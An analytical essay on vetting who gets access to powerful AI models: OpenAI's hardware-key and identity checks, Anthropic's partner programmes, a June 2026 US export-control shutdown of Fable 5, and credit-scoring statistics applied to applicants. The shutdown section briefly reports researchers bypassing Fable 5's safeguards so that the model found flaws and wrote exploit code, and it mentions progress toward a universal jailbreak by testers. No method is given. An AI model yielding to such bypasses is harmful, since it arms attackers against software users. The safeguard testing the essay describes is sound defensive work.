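The key is a small device that holds a secret number. At login, OpenAI's site sends the device a challenge, and the device uses the number to sign a reply without revealing the number itself. The reply works only for the genuine site, so a thief who lures the user to a copy of the login page cannot log in with it. Phones and password managers can store similar credentials, called passkeys, but often copy them between devices. According to its troubleshooting page, OpenAI therefore rejects those for this purpose and requires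 a key whose secret cannot leave the hardware. When the user registers the key, it also sends signed information about its hardware model, so OpenAI can tell a certified key from software imitating one.

OpenAI moved the deadline at least once. In May it told individuals using its most permissive models to adopt the stricter login by 1 June, and it let organisations attest instead that their own login systems resisted phishing. Biometric Update later reported that the hardware requirement would start on 1 September, and Yubico (2026), which sells the keys, announced that day that it was in force. OpenAI's troubleshooting page gives existing individual users until 1 October, so they seem to have had an extra month. Yubico described the rule as covering all members of the programme, but OpenAI's page applies it to individuals and sends organisations through a separate process.

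A hardware key is good evidence that the person logging in has the device the approved user registered. However, the approved user could lend the key to a colleague, and the key doesn't show what the person using it intends. It still makes stolen passwords much less useful, and it is harder to share among fifty people than a password.

Honest users can also lose access. Someone who loses every registered key can start recovery with a saved recovery code but must wait 48 hours. Without a code, they may lose the account permanently. If a member's security settings fall below the standard, OpenAI can withdraw trusted access and require a new identity check. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also had to remove some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process, and it told them to reapply with no guarantee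 of approval.

### What the developer takes on trust

| Point | What a developer can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID, hardware key, an organisation's account | That the approved person is at the keyboard |
| Employer | An application submitted by the organisation's administrator | That the organisation gives access only to suitable staff |
| Purpose | The work described in the application and, later, the requests | That the user has permission to test the target |
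| Competence | What the organisation reports about its security work | That the applicant will use the skill for defence |

Purpose is by far the hardest of these to check. OpenAI asks what defensive work an applicant has in mind and allows tests only on systems that the user owns or has permission to examine. But uploading a company's code does not prove that a user has permission to attack its systems. A developer could verify some targets by asking the user to post a verification code on the target website, as website owners already do to prove they control a domain when they apply for security certificates. This would not help with software that runs on thousands of other people's machines, because legitimate researchers and criminals can both study a copy of it.

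An applicant's competence is also useful evidence. OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a hospital security team with a long record of fixing flaws would do well on that test. However, the same skills make a dishonest applicant more dangerous, so a developer that approves people because they are skilled needs separate reasons to believe they are honest.

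In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect the additional identification and information about professional use to prevent all misuse. They work alongside the model's remaining safeguards. For its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires separate approval of the organisation and verifies its security arrangements. Requests through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from listed internet addresses. These requirements help establish where the model will be used more than why, but OpenAI can at least confirm that they are met.

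### Anthropic's chosen partners

Anthropic was more selective with Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. The project gave Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first model of this class, to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. By early June it included roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic then let them upgrade to Mythos 5.

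Anthropic starts with well-known software companies, so it does not have to judge thousands of strangers. Such companies have a track record, a public address and a lot to lose from misuse. Anthropic still depends on each partner to control its own staff, and a partner's reputation is weak evidence about individual employees.

Selection also favours organisations that the developer already knows. A small water company may need help finding flaws more urgently than a large technology firm, but it is less likely to have a contact at Anthropic. An open application process would give it a chance, but attackers could apply too. In June Anthropic was planning a broader programme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to, though Axios reported that the programme had no clear timeline.

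The company also announced a trusted-access programme for biology. Selected researchers would use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. Anthropic expected to start with a small number of people from various life science organisations, covering both basic research and work closer to treatments. The announcement described the intended members but not the tests they would have to pass.

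Such a programme was needed partly because Anthropic had blocked so much. It had previously stopped a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. With Fable 5 it diverted most biology and chemistry requests, because it worried that well-resourced attackers could use research that looked ordinary. One of its examples was designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

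Institutional checks are probably more informative in biology than in cybersecurity, because a biologist usually needs a laboratory, materials and colleagues, while a security researcher may need only a laptop. A gatekeeper could ask a biologist's employer or biosafety committee (which reviews risky experiments at many institutions) whether a project exists. But a real project can still hide a second one that nobody mentioned, and a vaccine researcher has no obvious need for a model that will also write attack code, so it makes sense to limit even a respected biologist to help with biology.

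### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a Commerce Department export-control directive to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An export control normally forbids a transfer unless the government licenses it, and in this case a Canadian engineer typing a question in San Francisco could count as a transfer.

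The directive took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut out American citizens too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the method gave no access to the abilities that made Mythos special. It said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but officials could repeat the comparison. If the result holds, cutting off Fable 5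 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, so it came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards. Mythos 5's users were easier to check because it had a short list of known customers, while almost anyone could open an account and use Fable 5. Officials could approve an organisation by name, and Anthropic could tell which accounts belonged to it.

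The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to important new models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for joint research.

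Anthropic did not announce any way of checking users' nationality. The government withdrew the criterion and accepted changes to the safeguards, which Anthropic could apply to every user without knowing anything about them.

### When the gatekeeper cannot observe the criterion

A gatekeeper acts on evidence about an applicant, so a rule can separate two groups only as well as the evidence does. Suppose Anthropic's records had looked exactly the same for citizens and foreign nationals. Any rule based on those records would then have approved both groups at the same rate:

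P(approved | foreign national) = P(approved | citizen).

The directive required the left-hand side to be zero, so the right-hand side must be zero too, and the only rule that complies is to refuse everyone.

Real records are more informative than that, but a ban without exceptions leaves no room for a good guess. Say, with invented figures, that a service has 10 million users, of whom 4 million are foreign nationals, and that billing addresses correctly mark 95 per cent of the foreign nationals as foreign. If the developer blocks everyone marked as foreign, the number of foreign nationals who still have access is

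4,000,000 × 0.05 = 200,000.

Each would breach the order. The developer would also block some Americans with foreign addresses. Billing addresses would be adequate for choosing a bill's currency, but not for complying with the order.

A passport is better evidence because it shows nationality. A standard American driving licence generally does not, so even a government ID check may not establish it. Collecting passports from millions of people takes time, creates a valuable target for thieves and would drive away some harmless users. It also misses people who use the model through another company. If a bank gives an AI assistant to all its employees, or a software firm builds one into its product, the developer knows the business but not the individuals. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised AI developers and their customers after the directive to consider whether they needed internal controls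 to establish users' nationality.

The directive could have required Anthropic to take reasonable steps within a set period. The November chip rule similarly requires exporters to ask about a data centre's customers and resolve any doubts before shipping. Such a standard allows for some mistakes, but the gatekeeper can meet it. OpenAI deals with the same difficulty by basing approval largely on things it can check, such as an identity document, and having applicants promise to use the model for a stated purpose, which it can partly monitor afterwards. A later section considers whether nationality is a fair criterion.

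### Who should choose the recipients

Before the Fable 5 dispute was over, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release.

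OpenAI complied the next day. Accounts differ on how much power the government had. Sam Altman had told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent a list of customers and received feedback, but they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers.

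On 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 became generally available, a White House official denied that the government had given any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), pointing out that the June executive order rules out mandatory federal licensing of model releases. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the directive that shut down its main competitor's best models, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse. The Decoder thought the episode showed how voluntary the government's review really was.

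Altman accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI said it had agreed to the process because this seemed the best way to get a wider release within weeks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company didn't want the process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders who needed them.

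Anthropic's objection was slightly different. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. One could accept that power and still think officials should not go through a developer's customer list. Vetting a customer, such as a hospital in Ohio, requires information about that customer, which safety tests of the model don't provide.

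There is a reasonable case for involving the government in that second judgement. Intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking company is a front for a foreign state, which neither a registry search nor an ID check would reveal. Developers also have a commercial reason to admit large customers and to keep their best models away from competitors, whereas officials earn no revenue from approvals and answer, at least indirectly, to people a mistake would harm.

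But officials know much less about most applicants than the developer does, since the developer can see an account's history and has engineers who understand the proposed work. Officials who review each customer will be slow when there are thousands, and they have little reason to hurry, since they get blamed for bad approvals but rarely for refusals. Secret criteria make this worse, because a rejected company cannot correct a mistake or show that it has improved.

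A better arrangement would give each check to whoever has the evidence for it. The government could publish minimum standards and warn developers about specific organisations, while developers handled ordinary applications and kept records for inspection. A refusal based on secret intelligence would still be hard to contest, so an independent official with access to the intelligence should hear appeals. Developers could still favour their friends within the standards, as they already do, but publishing the standards would make this easier to notice.

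### Access for allies

Foreign defenders have a particular interest in who decides which organisations get access. The 26 June approval restored access to Mythos 5 only for US organisations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones. According to WIRED, OpenAI planned to add some international partners about a week after its GPT-5.6 preview began.

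The US government can argue that it has no authority over how a foreign body guards its access, and that a powerful hacking tool could leak through an ally as easily as an enemy. It may also want American defenders to fix their systems first. European companies and public bodies can answer that they run much of the same software. If American firms find the flaws and publish fixes, everyone benefits, but software written and used only in Europe may go unexamined while attackers look for other tools.

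The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has a case for access whether or not it is a customer. Before the launch, it tested Fable 5's safeguards and, in a brief initial period, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. As Anthropic described it, the directive covered every foreign national and stated no exception for official testers. That would have excluded most of the institute's staff when the government was worried about ways round the safeguards. An exception for named testing bodies would have been easy to apply, because Anthropic already knew who they were.

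## Building a risk score for applicants

After a gatekeeper has checked an applicant's owners, funding, purpose and security, it has to combine the results. Reviewers can do this by judgement, but two reviewers may weigh the same facts differently, and it is hard to tell afterwards which one was right. Lenders had the same problem with loan applications, and large lenders now commonly use a scorecard, a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. They add up the points and use the totals to rank applicants by risk.

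### How lenders build a scorecard

A lender starts with old loans whose outcomes it knows and labels each one good or bad by a fixed rule. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied small loans in Spain and counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. The lender then chooses predictors, such as income or time at the current address, using only facts it had when it made the decision. It sorts each predictor into groups and gives every group a weight of evidence:

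weight of evidence = ln(share of all good loans in the group ÷ share of all bad loans in the group),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Say, with invented figures, that a lender has 9,000 good loans and 1,000 bad ones. Borrowers who had lived at their address for over five years took out 50 per cent of the good loans but only 25 per cent of the bad ones, so their group's weight is ln 2, or 0.69. Borrowers who had moved within the past year took out 10 per cent of the good loans and 30 per cent of the bad ones, which gives ln(1/3), or −1.10. A weight of zero would mean that belonging to the group is no evidence either way.

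Simply adding the weights for every predictor would count some evidence twice, because people who stay long at one address also tend to stay long in one job. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, deals with this by finding the numbers a and b that best fit the past outcomes in

ln(good:bad odds) = a + b₁ × weight₁ + b₂ × weight₂ + …

Odds of 50:1 mean fifty good loans for every bad one. When two predictors overlap, their b values typically fall below 1.

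Logarithms of odds are awkward to work with, so lenders convert them into points:

score = offset + factor × ln(good:bad odds), where factor = points to double the odds ÷ ln 2.

The manual for Toad, a software package for building scorecards, uses the example of a lender that wants 600 points to mean odds of 50:1 and every 20 extra points to double the odds. Then

factor = 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.85

offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1.

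| Score | Good:bad odds | Chance of a bad loan |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 12.5:1 | 7.4% |
| 580 | 25:1 | 3.8% |
| 600 | 50:1 | 2.0% |
| 620 | 100:1 | 1.0% |

If b is 0.8 for time at the current address, a borrower who has been there over five years gains 28.85 × 0.8 × 0.69, or about 16 points, and a recent mover loses about 25.

The lender then tests the scorecard on loans it did not use to build it, preferably later ones, since the scorecard will have to work on future applicants. It should test both ranking and calibration. Lenders often measure ranking by the chance that the scorecard puts a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect scorecard. Calibration means that predicted default rates match actual ones, so about one in 51 of the loans scored at 600 should go bad. In a recession, defaults might double among all borrowers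 while their order stayed the same. The scorecard would still rank well, but its predicted default probabilities would all be too low.

Newer machine-learning models sometimes predict better than logistic regression. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, an online textbook chapter, says lenders still use the older method partly because they can easily audit it and explain a refusal. Such explanations would also help applicants for AI access, because a developer could tell a rejected researcher which missing evidence lowered their score the most.

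### What scoring did for a car lender

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Until June 2001, dealership staff judged applicants by talking to them, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front. The company then began scoring applicants from credit-bureau records. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and let safer ones borrow more to buy better cars. Interest rates hardly varied with the score, because most were already at or near the legal maximum.

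Einav and colleagues compared 2000 with the twelve months from July 2001. The company had not scored its earlier applicants, so they sorted applicants from both periods into three risk groups by income and existing debts. Profit per loan rose by $1,059 in the low-risk group, $1,102 in the middle group and $1,205 in the high-risk group. The average loan was around $9,000.

Better screening explains most of the gain on high-risk loans. The share of high-risk applicants who bought a car fell from 23.5 to 11.9 per cent, and the default rate among those buyers fell from 70 to 62 per cent. Low-risk applicants bought cars about as often as before and defaulted only slightly less. The company earned more from them because they took out larger loans at high interest. Einav and colleagues conclude that screening and more generous lending had effects of similar size.

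Screening looks less beneficial per applicant than per loan. Before handling costs, profit per high-risk applicant fell by $11 because the company made fewer loans to this group. It rose by $105 after deducting the roughly $1,000 the company estimated it spent handling each loan.

Comparing two years cannot rule out that something else changed, although rising unemployment should have made the second year worse. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) provides stronger evidence from another experiment in car lending, which randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower incidence of default. According to the published version, humans and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones. This weakens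 the case for leaving hard cases to experienced reviewers, but car lenders see a great many defaults, an advantage that an AI gatekeeper lacks.

Scoring may also replace some of what local staff know. In a 2009 draft, Einav and colleagues found little sign that profits at different dealerships had converged, but the later journal article, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that scoring narrowed the gaps.

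The car lender was more generous to applicants with good scores, and a gatekeeper could copy this fairly directly by using tiered access to give them more capability. A gatekeeper would find it much harder to learn as the lender did. About 35 per cent of the lender's loans defaulted within a year, so it soon had thousands of bad outcomes to learn from. Even so, half the borrowers in its safest third failed to repay in full.

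### Too few bad outcomes to learn from

An AI gatekeeper may have only a few confirmed cases of serious misuse among its recipients, or none. The worst outcomes, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help, may never have occurred. With no bad cases, the weight of evidence has a zero in the denominator, so the method cannot be used.

A few cases are hardly better. Imagine that a developer has three confirmed misusers, two of them companies less than a year old, and that such companies make up 10 per cent of harmless recipients. On the lender's scale, with b set at 1, being new costs an applicant

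28.85 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.67) ≈ −55 points.

If only one of the three had been a new company, the penalty would be about 35 points. A single case therefore changes the estimated odds by a factor of two, and the difference would count against honest start-ups in their scores.

A gatekeeper could get more data by counting lesser offences, such as sharing an account or reselling access. These are worth predicting for their own sake, but a student who lends a login to a friend may have little in common with someone planning to shut down a power station. A scorecard trained on account sharing would probably predict carelessness rather than intent to cause harm.

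The labels are also less reliable than a lender's. A bank knows when a borrower misses a payment, but a gatekeeper may never discover misuse and will then count the recipient as good. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes a similar problem in medicine. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and on how bad the symptoms are, so diagnosed patients are not typical of all sick people. The survey's correction requires knowing how likely each kind of sick person is to be diagnosed. For AI access, the gatekeeper would need to know how likely it is to catch each kind of misuser, and that chance is presumably lowest for the most skilled. Without that information, the scorecard would partly predict who gets caught rather than who misuses access.

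### What a clean record can show

Banks have a milder form of this problem with loans to governments and other banks, which can go years without a default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, thought it imprudent to put the risk at zero in such cases, so they calculated the highest default rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no defaults.

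Suppose a developer has approved n recipients and none has misused its access. If each independently had a chance p of misuse, the probability of a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 recipients the exact bound is 0.99 per cent, the same figure that Pluto and Tasche calculate for 300 borrowers. For a programme of 200 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in June, it would be about 1.5 per cent. Since the bound is 3/n, a clean record among n recipients cannot rule out a misuse rate that would produce about three misusers in the next n. That rate may be tolerable for rented chips but not for help with biological weapons.

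Pluto and Tasche also show how to use a ranking. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, the safest, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none has defaulted. A borrower in grade A should be no riskier than one in grade C, so the bank can count the clean record of all 800 when it estimates the risk in grade A. The upper bounds are 0.37 per cent for A, 0.43 per cent for B and 0.99 per cent for C. A developer with three tiers of access could do the same only if it had ranked its recipients correctly, but it has no misuse cases to check the ranking against.

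The formula also assumes that recipients are independent. Fifty accounts at one company are closer to one recipient than to fifty, because they share an administrator and a security system. In banking, a good year for the economy can keep many weak borrowers from defaulting. When Pluto and Tasche allow for such links by assuming a correlation of 12 per cent, the minimum for corporate loans in international capital rules, grade C's bound rises from 0.99 to 2.78 per cent. Recipients of an AI model might similarly all behave well until someone publishes a way round its safeguards.

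Poor detection raises the bound as well. If the developer would notice only one misuser in five, a clean record among 300 recipients is compatible with a misuse rate of

3 ÷ (0.2 × 300) = 5 per cent.

A record of how people used an old model is less relevant to a new one. Two hundred people who did no harm with GPT-5.4-Cyber may have wanted to do harm but lacked the opportunity, so the developer should not add their record unchanged to the record for GPT-6 Cyber.

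*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) notes that some critics find upper bounds too conservative, although banks apparently use them widely. Someone also has to choose the 95 per cent confidence level. The paper's Bayesian alternative avoids that choice by starting from a prior belief about the rate and updating it with the record. However, the prior can affect the estimate more than the evidence does. If a developer starts by treating every misuse rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then sees no misuse among 300 recipients, it should estimate the rate at 1 in 302, or 0.33 per cent. If it starts by expecting 1 in 1,000, about as firmly as if it had already observed 1,000 recipients, it should estimate 0.08 per cent. A gatekeeper that wants to approve people could choose a prior that allows it to do so, so the upper bound seems the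 better figure to publish.

### The outcomes of refused applicants

Scorecards are also limited because the gatekeeper never learns how the applicants it refused would have behaved. Statisticians call this the "selective labels problem", and lenders try to estimate the missing outcomes through what they call "reject inference".

Kozodoi and colleagues had unusually good data on how far accepted customers differ from applicants as a whole. Monedo, which issued the Spanish loans, had accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047 by its normal process, but it had also approved 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of the loans approved by the normal process, 39 per cent went bad, compared with 66 per cent of those approved at random. A lender that tested its scorecard only on accepted customers would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of lending to the people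 who apply.

Of the methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tried for handling refused loan applicants, assuming that all of them were bad did worst. A scorecard trained that way ranked a good loan above a bad one only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that ignored refused applicants. Their own method, which labels only the refused applicants for whom a preliminary model gives a confident prediction, reached 82 per cent. They describe reject inference as a difficult problem with modest potential, and gained more from correcting the tests of a scorecard than from correcting the scorecard itself. A security team that treats everyone it has refused as a known attacker is using the method that did worst.

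How much we can infer about refused applicants depends on why the gatekeeper refused them. If the decision depended only on recorded facts, and the gatekeeper approved at least some applicants of every kind, similar approved applicants can stand in for the refused ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both conditions for exact answers. AI gatekeepers will often break the first, for example by refusing someone because of an intelligence warning that isn't recorded in the file. They break the second whenever a rule excludes a whole group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling some of the gaps with expert judgement where experts consistently agree. That seems reasonable if the experts have seen many outcomes, but reviewers of AI access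 have seen few, so their agreement may reflect only shared prejudice.

Where neither condition holds, the honest answer is a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds for cases in which unrecorded factors influenced past approvals. A simple version shows the idea. Out of 1,000 applicants, a developer approves 600, and six of them misuse their access. The 400 it refused might all have been harmless or all dangerous, so the misuse rate among all applicants lies somewhere between

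6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6 per cent and (6 + 400) ÷ 1,000 = 40.6 per cent.

If the developer assumes that refused applicants are between one and five times as risky as approved ones, the range shrinks to between 1 and 2.6 per cent. Nearly all the precision comes from this assumption, so the developer should state it next to the result.

Random approval replaces the assumption with evidence. The lender Monedo used it, but about 1,300 of its 1,967 random loans went bad. A developer could accept the risk of something similar for access that it can monitor and withdraw. It might randomly select a few applicants it would normally refuse, give them a version of a model with slightly fewer refusals, log their work closely and see how many used it as they had said they would. This would mostly reveal false refusals and minor abuse. It would miss serious misuse unless such misuse were common, since the developer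 would need about 30,000 random approvals with no serious misuse to bring the upper bound on its rate down to 1 in 10,000.

Random approval is unacceptable for the most dangerous access. Approving the wrong applicant for a model that can help design a virus could kill people who never agreed to the experiment, and closing the account afterwards would not undo the harm. Selling chips to randomly chosen suspicious buyers would be just as hard to reverse.

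A gatekeeper can still check its refusals by investigating a random sample of refused applicants more thoroughly, without giving them access. It could visit an applicant's office or telephone the supposed research partner. If half the refused companies turned out to be real businesses with real projects, that would suggest the scorecard was too harsh, although it would not prove that all of them were safe.

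### Applicants who change to fit the score

A borrower cannot easily acquire ten years of repaid debts, but an applicant for AI access can rewrite its project plan overnight. Computer scientists call the problem of scoring people who respond to the score strategic classification. A dishonest applicant will fake a sign of good character if

increase in the chance of approval × value of access > cost of faking it.

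A polished website with staff biographies might cost $500 and raise the chance of approval by 10 percentage points (again, invented figures). An extortionist who expects to make $50,000 from the model gains $5,000 on average by buying one. A hobbyist who values access at $2,000 would gain only $200, so he doesn't buy one. The scorecard then gives the extortionist the higher score. A sign that costs everyone the same can therefore make the scorecard less accurate, because the applicants with the most to gain are the ones who pay for it.

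Evidence that an applicant is harmless is useful only if it is harder for dangerous applicants to produce than for harmless ones. For example, a security researcher who has reported flaws to software companies for five years can link to the companies' acknowledgments. An impostor would have to spend years finding flaws, or steal or rent the identity of someone who had.

Most written material is easy to fake, because a language model can produce a research plan, a security policy and a reference letter in minutes. Company age can be faked too, since a criminal can buy a dormant company that has filed accounts for a decade. Evidence is harder to fake when the gatekeeper gets it directly from a third party, such as an auditor's confirmation of several years' revenue. Evidence that is expensive to produce helps only if the expense is large for the particular applicant. A foreign intelligence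 service can pay for offices, staff and genuine audits, so this kind of evidence works better against ordinary criminals than against states.

Human reviewers may be no harder to game than a formula. Indarte (2021) notes in *Rise of the Machines*, slides on the randomised car-loan experiment, that human underwriters fell furthest behind the algorithm where strategic manipulation was most rewarding. This evidence comes from loans, though, and a model that reads an applicant's essays might be easier to fool than one that reads credit records.

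A reasonable compromise is for gatekeepers to publish the kinds of evidence they score but keep the exact points private. Keeping all of the scoring secret would prevent honest applicants from learning what evidence to supply, and a patient attacker could still work out some of the rules by applying under several names. Gatekeepers should also award points for measures that are worth having even when an applicant takes them only to raise its score, such as better locks on its server rooms.

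### A sample scorecard

If there are too few misuse cases to fit a logistic regression, a gatekeeper can ask experts to set the points. The points in the following scorecard are invented for illustration, and no one has tested them against outcomes. Higher totals mean less concern.

| Evidence | Full points | Part points | No points | How hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and owners | 20: independent records confirm everyone | 10: some gaps | Owners unknown | Moderate; a friend can pose as the owner |
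| Track record | 20: outsiders confirm three years of relevant work | 8: outsiders confirm a shorter record | None | Hard |
| Purpose | 15: a third party confirms the project, and the request fits it | 7: the request fits, on the applicant's word | Request does not fit | Easy without the third party |
| Money | 15: a bank or auditor confirms enough to pay for the work | 7: enough, but the source is unclear | Not enough | Moderate |
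| End users | 15: the applicant names them, and the gatekeeper confirms its controls | 7: the applicant names them and promises not to resell | Unknown | Easy if it is only a promise |
| Security | 15: an inspector or technical test confirms it | 7: the applicant describes it | Weak | Hard to fool an inspector |

Legal bars stay outside the total. Otherwise a company on a sanctions list could make up for it with good locks.

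The eight-month-old logistics company might get 20 points for its confirmed owners and 7 each for purpose, end users and security. It would get none for its track record, and none for funding if it has raised only $2 million towards a $6.48 million order, so its total would be 41. A hospital security team would score 92 if it got full marks for everything except security, which it has only described.

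A well-funded front company could score higher than the logistics company. It gets 20 points for a convincing nominee owner, and it might add 8 for a short record of real work, 15 for money, 15 for a secure building, and 7 each for a plausible purpose and a list of users. That makes 72, which puts the front above an honest start-up. The experts could give track record more weight, but this would hurt the start-up more than the front. It would be better to use the score to decide which claims to investigate, and to look hardest at points that rest on a single document.

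These totals only rank applicants, as do any bands a gatekeeper makes from them. A score of 72 does not mean a 72 per cent chance of being harmless, and the 31-point gap between the front and the start-up does not correspond to any ratio of odds. On the lender's scale, 20 points double the odds because the lender fitted the scale to thousands of outcomes and checked it on later loans. A ranking is enough to decide whom to examine first, but choosing a sensible cut-off also requires some idea of the base rate. An applicant's rank may change with usage after approval.

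The output would be a probability if it estimated how often recipients with a given score misuse their access. If a band of 300 recipients showed no misuse and detection were perfect, the gatekeeper could report an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the band's misuse rate. That bound would apply to the whole band and would not distinguish a careful hospital from an impostor waiting to misuse its access. Experts might add their own estimate of 1 in 1,000, but it would remain an opinion until the gatekeeper had followed about 3,000 such recipients without finding a case of misuse.

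## Choosing whom to approve, refuse or investigate

To turn a ranking into decisions, the gatekeeper needs the base rate, the share of dangerous applicants in the whole pool before any check. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a restricted model and that 20 of them are dangerous. A check flags 90 per cent of the dangerous applicants and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. (These figures, and those in every calculation below about AI applicants, are invented.)

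| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 2,000 | 2,018 |
| Passed | 2 | 97,980 | 97,982 |
| All applicants | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Only 18 of the 2,018 flagged applicants, or 0.9 per cent, are dangerous, so a security team that treated every flagged person as an attacker would be wrong about 99 per cent of the time. Harmless applicants outnumber dangerous ones by about 5,000 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more flags than catching most of the dangerous ones. A flag is still informative, because it raises an applicant's chance of being dangerous from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 112.

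The result depends heavily on what share of applicants are dangerous. If 200 of the applicants were dangerous instead of 20, the same check would be correct for 8 per cent of the people it flagged. A gatekeeper that knows of only three past misusers cannot tell whether its pool contains 20 dangerous applicants or 200.

### Where to set the cut-off

Let p be the probability that an applicant will misuse access, B the benefit of serving a harmless applicant, and H the expected harm from serving a dangerous one. Approval is worthwhile on average if

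(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B ÷ (B + H).

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, give the same rule in a general form. Their cut-off is k ÷ (k + 1), where k is the loss from one kind of error relative to the other. Here k is B ÷ H, the loss from a false refusal divided by the loss from a false approval.

If B is $10,000 and H is $1 billion, the cut-off is a risk of about 1 in 100,000. The flagged applicants are far above it, and even those who passed the check have a risk of about 2 in 100,000, twice what the rule allows. Approving everyone who passed would bring 97,980 × $10,000, or about $980 million, in benefits and 2 × $1 billion, or $2 billion, in expected harm, so the gatekeeper should refuse all applicants.

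Suppose the gatekeeper tries a stricter check, flagging anyone with a slightly doubtful score. This catches 95 per cent of the dangerous applicants but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 5,000 people. About 95,000 applicants pass, one of them dangerous. That proportion is still just above the cut-off, so the gatekeeper still cannot approve anyone, despite more than doubling its false alarms.

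If safeguards cut H to $100 million under the original check, the cut-off rises to about 1 in 10,000 and everyone who passed qualifies. The benefits are still $980 million, but the expected harm from the two dangerous applicants whom the check missed is only $200 million, which leaves $780 million. To do as well without the safeguards, the check would have to catch 99 per cent of dangerous applicants instead of 90. A gatekeeper with only a handful of known misuse cases could not show that its check was that good, whereas testers can measure a safeguard by trying to get round it.

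For these reasons, tiers and limits on use can matter more than a better score. A developer might keep blocking some requests after approval, as OpenAI does in its Daybreak programme, or cap how much a new recipient can do in its first month. Limits also make access less useful to harmless users. If they reduced B to $8,000, the surplus would fall from $780 million to about $584 million, which is still far better than refusing everyone.

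### Harm that refusal would prevent

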